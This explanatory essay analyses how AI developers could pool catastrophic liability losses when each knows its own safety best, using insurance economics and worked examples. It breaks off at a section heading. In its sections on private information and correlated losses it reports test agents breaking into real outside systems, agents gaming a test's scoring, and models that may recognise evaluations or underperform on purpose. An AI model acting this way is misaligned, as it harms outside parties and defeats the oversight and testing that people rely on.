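# Pooling catastrophic losses among AI developers when each knows its own safety best

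## The losses, the missing insurance and what only the developer knows

The companies that train the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, could each one day owe tens of billions of dollars for a single accident. A business facing a loss it couldn't bear usually buys insurance. No insurer sells that much cover for AI, so some proposals would have the developers cover one another, each paying part of the bill when one of them causes a disaster. How well this can work depends on what the members know about each other. Dividing the cost is a fairly simple calculation if everyone can see how dangerous each developer's systems are. But each developer knows a good deal about its own safety that its rivals don't, and one running a high risk has an obvious reason to keep quiet about it.

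These debts are legal liabilities, meaning duties to pay for harm done to others. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over harm from chatbots and over copyright in training data, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have broken into other people's websites. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (October 2026). Those insurers sell the cover, so they have some interest in a high estimate. The known bills are smaller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and its insurance did not fully cover it, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

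Much larger losses are easy to imagine. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a vendor many firms share. American developers may also lack the protection of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Analysts at Moody's doubt that it will cover AI companies, because an AI company's own model helps produce the content.

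### What insurers will sell

An insurance policy pays only up to a limit. Munich Re, one of the few companies selling cover specifically for errors by AI models, offers limits of up to $50 million, so a developer facing a $20 billion loss would need 400 such policies. Large developers have done somewhat better by combining policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times in October 2025, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, which is 1.5 percent of $20 billion. The biggest developers seem willing to buy more. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in a story carried by Hindustan Times that they would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

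Insurers took on most of the AI risk they carry without planning to. An older general liability policy may neither mention AI nor rule it out, and the trade calls such cover "silent". The broker Aon estimates that over 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent. Insurers have begun adding clauses, called exclusions, that remove AI losses from cover. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies across 49 states, according to the count in Bloomberg Law.

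That count probably makes the retreat look bigger than it is. An insurer that files an exclusion gains the option of using it, and AIG's spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law still describes the rollout as limited. The buyers' side is also resisting. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a backward step, and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded it.

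Policies that expressly name AI also have gaps. Some cover a model only if the customer has declared it in advance and uses it for its declared purpose. That suits a bank with one chatbot better than a laboratory already testing its next model. Others exclude "black-box" systems, whose workings the customer can't explain. Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control any given output of their models, so a policy with that exclusion might pay a frontier developer very little.

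Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, set 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that insurers are sorting AI risk by type, taking on some perils and refusing others. They worked from public materials such as product pages, so their map records what insurers advertise and may overstate what they would pay. More useful here is the list of six conditions they use for whether a risk is insurable at all:

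- the loss is accidental;
- someone can estimate its probability and size;
- losses to different customers are independent of each other;
- the largest possible loss has a bound;
- the premium is acceptable to both sides;
- the customer neither intends the loss nor grows careless once insured.

A developer's worst potential loss does badly on this list. It would usually be accidental, and the developer could pay a substantial premium. But there is almost no history for estimating its probability, its cost has no clear limit, and one fault in a widely used model could bring claims from many customers at once.

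Anthropic has told prospective investors much the same. In October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In passages that the National Law Review reproduces, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the exposure. It calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list risks broadly in this part of a filing, partly to protect themselves from later complaints, so the warning alone would be weak evidence, but the limits on the cover now sold also support it.

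The market may grow. The National Law Review compares it to cyber insurance, which began as implicit cover in ordinary policies, went through a period of exclusions and became a separate product. That is a fair reason to expect better cover for the many businesses that *use* AI, but it is less encouraging for a developer's worst case, because clearer wording would not reduce the loss.

### Some ways of carrying a loss

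Suppose ten bakeries in one town agree to split the cost of any fire at one of them. They have formed a *pool*, an arrangement in which members share each other's losses by an agreed rule. A $500,000 fire then costs each bakery $50,000. The owners could instead set up a *mutual*, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, who share the surplus in a good year and make up the shortfall in a bad one.

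A *captive* is an insurer owned by the one company it insures. A chain of two hundred bakeries could pay its captive $1 million a year and draw on the fund after a fire. This helps the chain save for losses, but nobody outside the chain shares them. In 2025, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI considered drawing on roughly $60 billion of investors' money, a form of self-insurance with the same weakness.

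*Reinsurance* is insurance that an insurer or a pool buys against its own large losses. The bakers' mutual might pay the first $2 million of claims in a year and have a reinsurer pay the rest. The *retention* is the part of a loss that a member must bear before the pool pays. With a retention of $20,000, the owner of the burnt bakery bears $20,000 of the $500,000 loss and the pool pays the other $480,000. The retention leaves each owner with some financial reason to prevent fires.

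Someone is *judgment-proof* when they cannot pay the full damages they are liable for, so the unpaid part does not deter them. Suppose a bakery worth $1 million has a gas explosion and owes its neighbours $5 million. The neighbours can collect at most $1 million and must bear the other $4 million themselves. Since the baker could never have paid that $4 million, the risk of owing it gave them no reason to buy a safer oven.

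Whether a leading AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at about $131 billion. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 percent of that, which would be painful but payable. A $200 billion judgment would exceed the company's cash, and Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It could try to sell more shares, but the accident would presumably have lowered their price. Pooling is therefore optional for the richest developers when the loss is $20 billion, but a smaller developer might have no other way to pay.

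### Losses that money can repair

A pool takes money from members that had no accident and gives it to the victims of the member that did. This works only if there are still members to pay and claimants to receive the money. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic's S-1 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No insurance arrangement can help with the existential ones, because human extinction would leave no claimants. Bloomberg Law similarly concedes that insurance may become largely irrelevant for harm on a civilisational scale.

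A pool can't pay out more than its members have between them, plus whatever reinsurance they have managed to buy, so a disaster that cost many trillions of dollars would leave most victims uncompensated even if every developer honoured its promise. A pool therefore suits losses between the few hundred million dollars that a developer can insure today and the members' combined means. If membership brought inspections with it, these might make the very worst accidents less likely as well, since a developer that tightens its security against a $20 billion theft also makes other thefts harder. But the payments themselves add no deterrent against an accident that nobody would survive, because nobody would be left to claim them.

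### What the developer knows and the others don't

A pool has to find out each member's risk before it can charge accordingly. *Private information* here means what a developer knows about its own safety and incident probability that the other members do not. It includes unpublished test results, near misses, security weaknesses and plans for future models.

A developer knows its own plans better than a pool does. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Only a limited set of partners had access in between. Amodei offers this as an example of costly caution, and it may well be one. But a pool that had set Anthropic's contribution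 that February based on the models on general sale would have left the Mythos-class models out of its assessment.

Incidents can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, gained access to real outside systems that they had been told were simulated. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, 2026, and the fourth, which happened that January, only in September. For months, no insurer or fellow pool member could have counted any of them.

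Anthropic discloses its security weaknesses only in general terms. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company admits in its S-1 that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. This does not tell investors where the gaps are. Outsiders would want that detail to judge the risk, but attackers would want it too.

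The best evidence that what only the developer knows matters comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Three METR researchers read the internal version, and their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. The review attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples withheld from the public version also led the researchers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

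This last finding is the important one for a pool. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of one of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic held the information that corrected that view. The evidence is limited to one company and one fairly light review, based solely on Anthropic's own internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

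A second review found a similar gap in what is known about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on this for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Much of the evidence behind METR's related work on the speed-up remains secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot". He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

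Those reasons are a particular problem for a pool of AI developers, because the other members would be Anthropic's competitors, the companies most able to use what it redacted. An outside evaluator can partly solve this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that build them. They were willing to show an intermediary at least some of what they wouldn't show each other.

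Even full access to a developer's files would not guarantee that a pool could judge its risk, because the developer may not know that risk very well itself. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one. As a small example, Anthropic missed the January incident when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts for similar cases in July, because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. For seven months, Anthropic could not have reported the incident to a pool, however honest it was.

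Tests of the models have a related weakness. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers believe, and may behave differently when they do. A model might also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. These errors would mostly make a model look safer than it is, so a pool that relied on members' own estimates could collect too little even if every member reported its estimate honestly.

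A developer knows its own risk incompletely but much better than its rivals do, and that difference is enough to cause two well-known problems. In adverse selection, riskier members tend to join a pool and safer ones tend to leave when the price does not reflect each member's risk. In moral hazard, a member has less reason to take care because others bear part of its losses.

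## A pool of four developers whose risks are known to all

Adverse selection and moral hazard both arise when members know different things, so this section starts with a pool where they all know the same things. The pool has four developers, each with $40 billion of wealth and a possible loss of $20 billion in the coming year. Two are safer, with a 1 percent chance of the loss, and two are riskier, with a 3 percent chance. Everyone knows which are which. The losses are independent, so an accident at one developer makes an accident at another no more likely. These numbers are illustrative, and a real accident could cost much less than $20 billion or much more.

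### Equal shares and a side payment

A developer's expected cost is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. On its own, a safer developer has an expected cost of $200 million a year and a riskier one $600 million. If the four agree to split every loss equally, one accident costs each of them $5 billion, and two accidents in a year cost each $10 billion. The four expected costs add up to $1.6 billion a year, so each member's expected cost becomes $400 million.

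No accident happens in about 92.2 percent of years, and nobody pays. Exactly one accident happens in 7.6 percent of years and exactly two in 0.2 percent. All four developers have accidents in about one year in 11 million. By joining, a safer developer swaps a 1 percent chance of losing half its wealth for a nearly 8 percent chance of losing something, usually an eighth of its wealth.

The standard deviation measures this kind of variation, roughly how far a year's cost tends to lie from the average. For a developer alone, it is $20 billion × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an accident. This is $1.99 billion for a safer developer and $3.41 billion for a riskier one. When losses are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The standard deviation is therefore $5.59 billion for the total loss of all four developers and $1.40 billion for a quarter share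 of it.

Equal sharing makes everyone's costs less variable, but each safer member pays an average of $200 million a year towards the riskier members' accidents. To correct this, each riskier member pays $200 million to a safer one at the start of the year, and the four then split any losses equally as before. This payment doesn't depend on what happens later, so it doesn't change the standard deviations.

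| | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost alone | $200 million | $600 million |
| Standard deviation alone | $1.99 billion | $3.41 billion |
| Expected cost with equal sharing | $400 million | $400 million |
| Upfront payment | receives $200 million | pays $200 million |
| Expected cost after the payment | $200 million | $600 million |
| Standard deviation in the pool | $1.40 billion | $1.40 billion |

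A *fair contribution* is a payment equal to the expected loss a member brings to the pool. The upfront payment makes all four contributions fair. The arrangement also has *budget balance*, which means that payments into the pool equal payments out, with no outside money.

### Why it shouldn't matter whose accident it was

Equal shares are only one way to divide a loss. A rule for dividing losses is efficient if no other rule would make one member better off without making another worse off. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) studies insurance companies that trade parts of their risks. It shows that under every efficient rule, what each member pays depends only on the total loss, not on whose accident caused it.

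To see why, suppose a developer that has an accident pays $11 billion of the $20 billion itself and the other three pay $3 billion each. The two safer developers, A and B, are equally likely to have the accident. A pays $11 billion if the accident is its own and $3 billion if it is B's, and the reverse is true of B. If they instead agreed to pay $7 billion each in both situations, their expected costs would stay the same but would vary less, so both would accept if they dislike risk. Similar deals remain possible until nobody's payment depends on whose accident it was.

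This counts against retentions, which make a member pay more for its own accident than for another member's. Retentions spread risk inefficiently, so they can be justified only as a way to keep members careful.

The general condition is short. Let vᵢ(yᵢ) be the harm that member i suffers from paying yᵢ, and let vᵢ′(yᵢ) be the extra harm from paying one dollar more, which rises as the payment grows. An efficient rule satisfies, in every outcome,

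k₁v₁′(y₁) = k₂v₂′(y₂) = k₃v₃′(y₃) = k₄v₄′(y₄),

where the payments add up to the total loss x and the k's are positive weights that reflect each member's bargaining position. Since every vᵢ′ rises with the payment, only one division of a given x satisfies the condition. The identity of the unlucky developer doesn't appear in it anywhere.

The shares take a very simple form if members have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with their wealth. We can then write the harm as e^(yᵢ/Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is the member's risk tolerance in dollars. (A developer with a tolerance of $20 billion would be roughly indifferent to a coin toss that either won it $20 billion or lost it $10 billion.) With constants absorbed into the k's, the condition becomes

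kᵢe^(yᵢ/Tᵢ) = λ,

where λ is the same for every member. Taking logarithms gives yᵢ = Tᵢ ln λ − Tᵢ ln kᵢ. Adding this up over all members gives x = T ln λ − Σ Tⱼ ln kⱼ, where T is the sum of the tolerances. Solving for ln λ and substituting it back gives

yᵢ = (Tᵢ/T)x + bᵢ,

where the bᵢ are fixed amounts that add up to zero. Each member pays a fixed fraction of the total loss, plus or minus a side payment.

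A developer's share of each loss, Tᵢ/T, does not depend on how likely it is to cause an accident. If all four developers have the same tolerance, each should bear a quarter of every loss, even though two of them are three times as likely to cause one. If one developer had a tolerance of $40 billion and the others $20 billion each, it should bear 40 percent of every loss, even if it were one of the safer two. Its expected cost would then be $640 million a year, and the others would owe it $440 million a year to bring its contribution down to the fair $200 million, the expected loss from its own accidents.

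If every developer has a tolerance of $20 billion, we can also calculate what the pool is worth to its members. A safer developer on its own would pay up to 20 × ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)) = $0.341 billion, or $341 million, to be rid of its risk for a year. In the pool with fair contributions, its equivalent cost is $253 million. A riskier developer's cost falls from $1,005 million to $653 million. Every developer gains, but without the side payment a safer developer's cost in the pool would be $453 million, and it would do better to leave.

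### Who decides the side payments

Borch's condition leaves the side payments open, and Borch (1962) doubted that a market could settle them. If every participant takes the market price as given, the result will not in general be efficient, so the participants have to negotiate. In *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, Buhlmann and Jewell (1979) proposed shortening the negotiation by requiring that no member profit from the others in the long run. They proved that only one rule satisfies both this fairness condition and efficiency. The simplest form of the fairness condition is the requirement of fair contributions.

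They also noticed that side payments are awkward because some members pay others even in a year with no losses. An AI developer might have to send a direct competitor $200 million every year. Buhlmann and Jewell therefore worked out the efficient rule for a pool in which no member may ever receive money on net. The rule divides the total loss into layers. Some members bear the lowest layer, and others join them in the layers above.

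If the four developers again have equal tolerances, the rule makes the two riskier members together pay the first $10.28 billion of a year's losses, and all four split the rest equally. A single $20 billion accident then costs each riskier member $7.57 billion and each safer member $2.43 billion, whichever member had it. The expected costs are again $600 million for each riskier member and $200 million for each safer one, but members pay nothing until there is an accident. A contribution collected only after a loss is called a *retrospective premium*. It avoids the annual payment to a rival, but it leaves more of the variation with the riskier members.

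Both theories depend on all companies sharing the same information about the risks. Buhlmann and Jewell assume this, as does Borch (1985) in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, who defends the assumption for reinsurance, where companies are supposed to deal in the utmost good faith and "no information is hidden". It would be a bold assumption for AI developers, given how much Anthropic redacted from its public risk report.

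### When accidents come together

Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose a pool has n identical members, each with a loss of variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' losses is ρ. (A correlation of 0 means that the losses show no tendency to occur together, and 1 means that they always do.) The variance of the total loss is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Each member pays 1/n of the total, so dividing by n² gives the variance of its payment:

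(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In a pool of four, the standard deviation falls to 50 percent of what it would be for a member alone if losses are uncorrelated, but only to 79 percent if the correlation is 0.5. When losses are correlated, adding more members doesn't help much, because the variance approaches ρσ² as n grows.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 57% | 79% |
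| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 32% | 71% |

*Each member's standard deviation in the pool, as a share of its standard deviation alone.*

For rare accidents, a correlation of 0.5 is very high. If two developers each have a 2 percent chance of an accident in a given year, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one has an accident, the other has a 51 percent chance of one in the same year. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises that chance from 2 percent to about 12 percent.

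A *common shock* is a single cause that produces losses at several members at once. Suppose a shock that would strike all four developers accounts for half of each safer developer's 1 percent risk and is also part of each riskier developer's 3 percent. Nobody's expected cost changes, so the fair contributions stay the same. But once in 200 years all four developers now each lose $20 billion, and each pays what it would have paid alone. The standard deviation of a member's payment rises from $1.40 billion to $1.84 billion, which for a safer developer is only slightly below the $1.99 billion it faces outside the pool.

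The best evidence so far on how correlated real developers' losses are comes from 2026, when models from four companies broke into outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found the following month that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. In four cases involving Anthropic's models, a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

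Four competitors disclosed the same kind of failure within about three months. All had been testing models that were newly good at hacking, in environments that were less isolated than intended. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each developer's safety problems are its own. Still, these were separate events with separate victims, and the immediate causes at OpenAI and Anthropic were different. The events were also more spread out than the disclosures, since one of Anthropic's cases dated from January. None of the incidents is known to have cost anything near $20 billion, and small failures may be more alike across companies than catastrophic ones.

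Another possible explanation is that such incidents were very likely at every developer. If each had a 90 percent chance of one during the year, all four would have one about two times in three, even without any correlation. But nobody knew in January that the chance was so high. A shared probability that might turn out high or low works like a correlation for a pool setting its contributions that month, because if it is high for one member it is high for all. The incidents are good evidence against independence, but they can't show whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.5.

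Insurers mostly worry that their customers' losses will be correlated, since many customers may rely on the same faulty model. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 80 percent of AI deployments depend on just three model providers. Leung and colleagues point out that the failure of a shared model would have no outside trigger like a hurricane and no obvious scale of severity. In a pool of developers, though, any damage the developer is liable for would be one member's loss. Market concentration makes a single loss larger and harder to predict, but it doesn't by itself make the members' losses coincide.

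Correlation also affects what a member should pay. In Borch's 1985 theory, the market premium for a risk depends partly on how it correlates with total claims. A developer whose accidents tend to coincide with the others' would pay more than its expected loss, because it would make claims when the others are least able to help. Contributions that are fair in the sense used here do not account for this correlation.

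### Members who are equally ignorant

The four developers know their probabilities exactly, which no real developer does. Göran Skogh, a Swedish economist, argued in 1999 that a pool can work without any probabilities, as long as no member knows more than the others. Faure and Porrini (2017), in *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy*, explain that an insurer needs an estimate because it must set its premium before the year begins. Members of a pool divide the losses afterwards, so they only have to agree on each member's share.

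The same mathematics applies if the four developers share a single unknown probability p of a loss and their losses are independent. Each one's expected cost is $20 billion × p whether it joins or not, and equal sharing halves its standard deviation. This holds whether p is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so a developer that dislikes risk gains from joining even if it never learns p.

Skogh and Wu (2005), in *The Diversification Theorem Restated*, showed that this still works when members differ in how much they dislike risk, and that sharing may leave them better off even when their losses differ in size or probability. Their example is two uninsured shipowners with similar ships, crews, cargoes and routes, who agree to split the loss if either ship goes down. Others with similar ships join, and owners with more at stake take more shares. Later the members introduce prepayments and safety rules.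 As they learn which ships are riskier, they adjust the shares so that the owners of safer ships stay.

Adjusting the shares requires knowing only the members' relative risks, as Wu (2005) points out in *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives*. If one farmer plants twice as much land as another under the same conditions, he can take twice the share of any loss, even if nobody knows how often crops fail. Similarly, if the four developers knew only that two of them were three times as risky as the other two, each riskier member could pay three-eighths of every loss and each safer member one-eighth, or $7.5 billion and $2.5 billion for a $20 billion accident. Those contributions are fair whatever the probabilities of an accident are. Buhlmann and Jewell's rule, which requires the probabilities themselves, gives contributions within $0.1 billion of these for a single accident.

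People seem willing to pool on these terms. Ahmed (2007), in *Decisions under unpredictable losses*, put 80 people at a Swedish university into groups of four and gave each person 80 tokens. Anyone who drew a black ball from a bucket lost 40 of them. Participants could talk freely and then bear the risk alone, share losses, or buy and sell insurance within the group. When nobody knew how many black balls there were, 90 percent chose equal sharing. In the last round, the four buckets held 10, 30, 50 and 70 black balls out of 100, and nobody knew which bucket belonged to whom. In that round, 85 percent still shared equally. No one bought or sold insurance in any round.

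The stakes were tiny, about 20 Swedish kronor per loss, and sharing in the earlier rounds may have made it awkward to refuse in the last one. The more important limitation for a pool of AI developers is that the participants didn't know their own buckets. Someone holding the bucket with 10 black balls had an expected loss of 4 tokens alone and 16 in the group, so they would have had good reason to refuse if they had known.

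AI developers meet only half of Skogh's condition. None of them knows its own probability of a catastrophic loss precisely, but each knows it better than its rivals do. Merely believing that members' risks differ may put some companies off a pool. Faure and Porrini report that BP and other large oil companies find their industry's pools for offshore accidents unattractive because they fear subsidising smaller operators that they consider riskier.

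### Betting on the number of accidents

Skogh's argument covers members who don't know their probabilities, but those members are still exposed to a year with many accidents. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky and several co-authors tried to address both problems. In *Catastrophe futures*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1999) considered new risks such as epidemics and climate change, and separated how many people a disaster will strike from which people it will strike. Mutual insurance can cover the uncertainty about who is struck, and securities that pay according to the number of victims can cover the uncertainty about how many are.

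The four developers would have a separate mutual policy for each possible number of accidents. If nobody has reason to think one member more likely than another to have an accident, each has a one-in-four chance of being the one affected in a year with exactly one accident. Under the kind of policy that Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu designed in *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (1996), the developer that has the accident receives $15 billion and the other three pay $5 billion each. In a year with two accidents, the two developers that have them receive $10 billion each and the other two pay $10 billion each. Every member bears an equal share of the total loss, and none of them needs to know how likely either kind of year is.

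The securities cover the number of accidents in a year. One might pay a dollar if there are exactly three accidents and nothing otherwise. A developer that fears such a year more than others do could buy it from someone less worried. But the developers can't protect themselves against a four-accident year by trading only with each other, because together they bear the whole $80 billion loss however they divide it. Outside investors would have to sell them that protection.

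The combination also requires fewer contracts. A separate security for every pattern of who does and doesn't have an accident would mean 16 securities for four members and over a million for twenty, while Cass and colleagues need only 10 and 42 contracts. The reduction is modest for a pool of four, so the more useful part of their work here is separating who has an accident from how many members do.

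Klimpel and Requate (2000), in *Financial Markets for Unknown Risks if Beliefs Differ*, object that Chichilnisky and Heal proved their result in general only for people with identical beliefs, a demanding assumption when the risks are unknown. The policies also depend on the right odds for who has the accident. With the original probabilities of 1 and 3 percent, if exactly one developer has an accident in a year, each riskier developer has a 38 percent chance of being the one, and each safer developer only 12 percent. A policy priced at 25 percent for everyone would be a bargain for the riskier members. Cass and colleagues can handle this by giving each type of member its own policies, but that requires knowing which type each developer is.

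## The same pool when each developer alone knows its risk

Suppose now that each of the four developers knows whether its own chance of a $20 billion loss is 1 or 3 percent, and nobody else does. Everyone still knows that there are two of each kind. The side payments that made contributions fair no longer work, because a riskier developer could claim to be safer and receive $200 million instead of paying it. The pool therefore has to offer every developer the same terms.

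For simplicity, this example also assumes that a reinsurer takes on the pool's risk at its expected cost. The pool can then promise to pay any member's loss in full, at one price fixed at the start of the year. No reinsurer offers anything like this for AI, so the example makes the pool look better than it would be in practice. Expected claims are $1.6 billion a year, so each member pays $400 million.

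### Why the safer developers leave

What a developer would pay depends on how much it dislikes risk. Assume logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth is equally bad for a rich company and a poor one. The highest price P that a safer developer would accept for full cover then satisfies, in billions of dollars,

ln(40 − P) = 0.99 ln 40 + 0.01 ln 20,

which gives P = 40 × (1 − 0.5^0.01) = 0.276, or $276 million. That is its expected loss of $200 million plus $76 million for being rid of the uncertainty. At $400 million, both safer developers do better without cover, so they leave. Expected claims for the remaining two average $600 million each, and the price rises to match. A riskier developer would pay up to $823 million, so these two stay.

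Other assumptions about risk give a similar result. With the constant risk tolerance of $20 billion used earlier, a safer developer would pay $341 million, which is still too little for it to stay in the pool. It would stay only if its tolerance were below about $15.7 billion.

Wealth makes more difference. With logarithmic utility, a safer developer worth $25 billion would pay up to $399 million to stay in the pool, so it would be almost indifferent at a price of $400 million. One worth $131 billion, thezvi's figure for Anthropic's cash, would pay only $217 million, so the richest safe developers would leave first. Very small developers might not join either, because they are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay damages beyond what they own. A developer worth $5 billion with a 1 percent risk would lose only $50 million a year on average, and most of the cover it bought for $400 million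 would protect its victims.

The general condition for the pool to hold is a *participation constraint*: each member must be at least as well off inside as outside. Let s and r be the safer and riskier probabilities, h the share of members who are riskier, L the loss and W each member's wealth. With logarithmic utility, the safer members stay if

(s + h(r − s))L ≤ W(1 − (1 − L/W)^s).

The left side is the average expected loss, which sets the price, and the right side is the most a safer member will pay. In the example, the condition is 200 + 400h ≤ 276 (in millions of dollars), so the safer members stay if no more than 19 percent of the pool's members are riskier. A pool with one riskier member in six would charge $267 million and keep its safer members. With one in five, it would charge $280 million, which is $4 million more than the safer members will pay, and they would leave.

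With more than two levels of risk, developers can leave in stages. If four developers have loss probabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8 percent, the first price is $750 million. The two safest would pay at most $276 million and $551 million, so they refuse. The price for the other two is then $1.2 billion. The 4 percent developer would pay at most $1.094 billion, so it leaves too, and only the 8 percent developer remains.

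### A menu of contracts

A single price fails because it doesn't vary with how much cover members want, the one thing they reveal freely. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers who can't observe a customer's risk and compete by offering different amounts of cover at different prices. Customers then reveal their risk by the contract they choose.

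Suppose the pool offers two contracts. One covers the whole loss at 3 cents per dollar of cover, the fair price for a riskier developer. The other costs 1 cent per dollar but covers only part of the loss. A safer developer will choose the cheaper contract. The pool can stop a riskier developer from choosing it too by keeping the partial cover small.

If the cheap contract pays C after an accident, a riskier developer will leave it alone as long as

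ln(W − rL) ≥ (1 − r) ln(W − sC) + r ln(W − L + C − sC).

The left side is its utility with full cover at its own fair price. The right side is what it gets by imitating a safer developer. It pays only sC, but with probability r it has an accident and must bear the uncovered part of the loss. This is the incentive constraint, and a menu that satisfies it for every type of member is *incentive compatible*. With the example's numbers it reads

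ln 39.4 ≥ 0.97 ln(40 − 0.01C) + 0.03 ln(20 + 0.99C),

and the largest C that satisfies it is $5.28 billion. So a safer developer can insure only about 26 percent of its loss, for $53 million a year, and must keep the other $14.72 billion. Any more cover at that price, and the riskier developers would take it too.

A retention keeps members careful, and here it also helps the pool identify safe developers. A large retention costs a developer less if it rarely has losses, so accepting one is credible evidence that the developer is safe.

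Providing this evidence is expensive for the safer developers, though. An arrangement's *equivalent cost* is the fixed yearly payment that a developer would find exactly as bad. For a safer developer, this is $276 million with no cover, $236 million with the cheap contract and $200 million with full cover at its fair price. The menu therefore gives it about half the benefit it would get if everyone knew its risk. The riskier developers each pay $600 million, just as they would if they were the only customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that this is wasteful, because the presence of riskier customers harms the safer ones without benefiting the riskier ones. If the riskier developers admitted their risk, each safer developer would be $36 million a year better off and nobody would be worse off.

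The menu also works only if the pool knows about all the cover a member has. A riskier developer that could buy the cheap contract from four insurers would have full cover at a third of its fair price. Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that each customer buys only one contract, and they defend this by pointing to real policies that become void if the customer has another. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later studied customers who can keep some of their insurance secret. When there are two types of customer, both buy the amount of cover that the safer type prefers at the average price, and the riskier type then buys more at its own fair price. For the four developers, the average price is 2 cents per dollar of cover. A safer developer with logarithmic utility would buy cover only below 1.98 cents, so it would end up with none. A pool of AI developers would therefore need to require members to disclose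 their other insurance.

In practice, a pool might instead start with a set of retentions its members find reasonable and ask whether any prices would make each type choose its own. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (Andraos and Ghossoub, 2026) gives the exact condition for such prices to exist when a single insurer faces any number of types. With two types, the extra cover in the fuller contract must be worth at least as much to the member it is meant for as to the other. For contracts with a simple deductible, and with types ordered by risk, suitable prices exist if and only if the deductible never rises as risk rises. The paper's customers judge risk by a different formula from the logarithmic one, but the direction is the same as in the example. So if a pool wanted its riskiest members to bear the largest retentions, perhaps to keep them careful, no prices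 would make them choose those contracts.

### When no menu is stable

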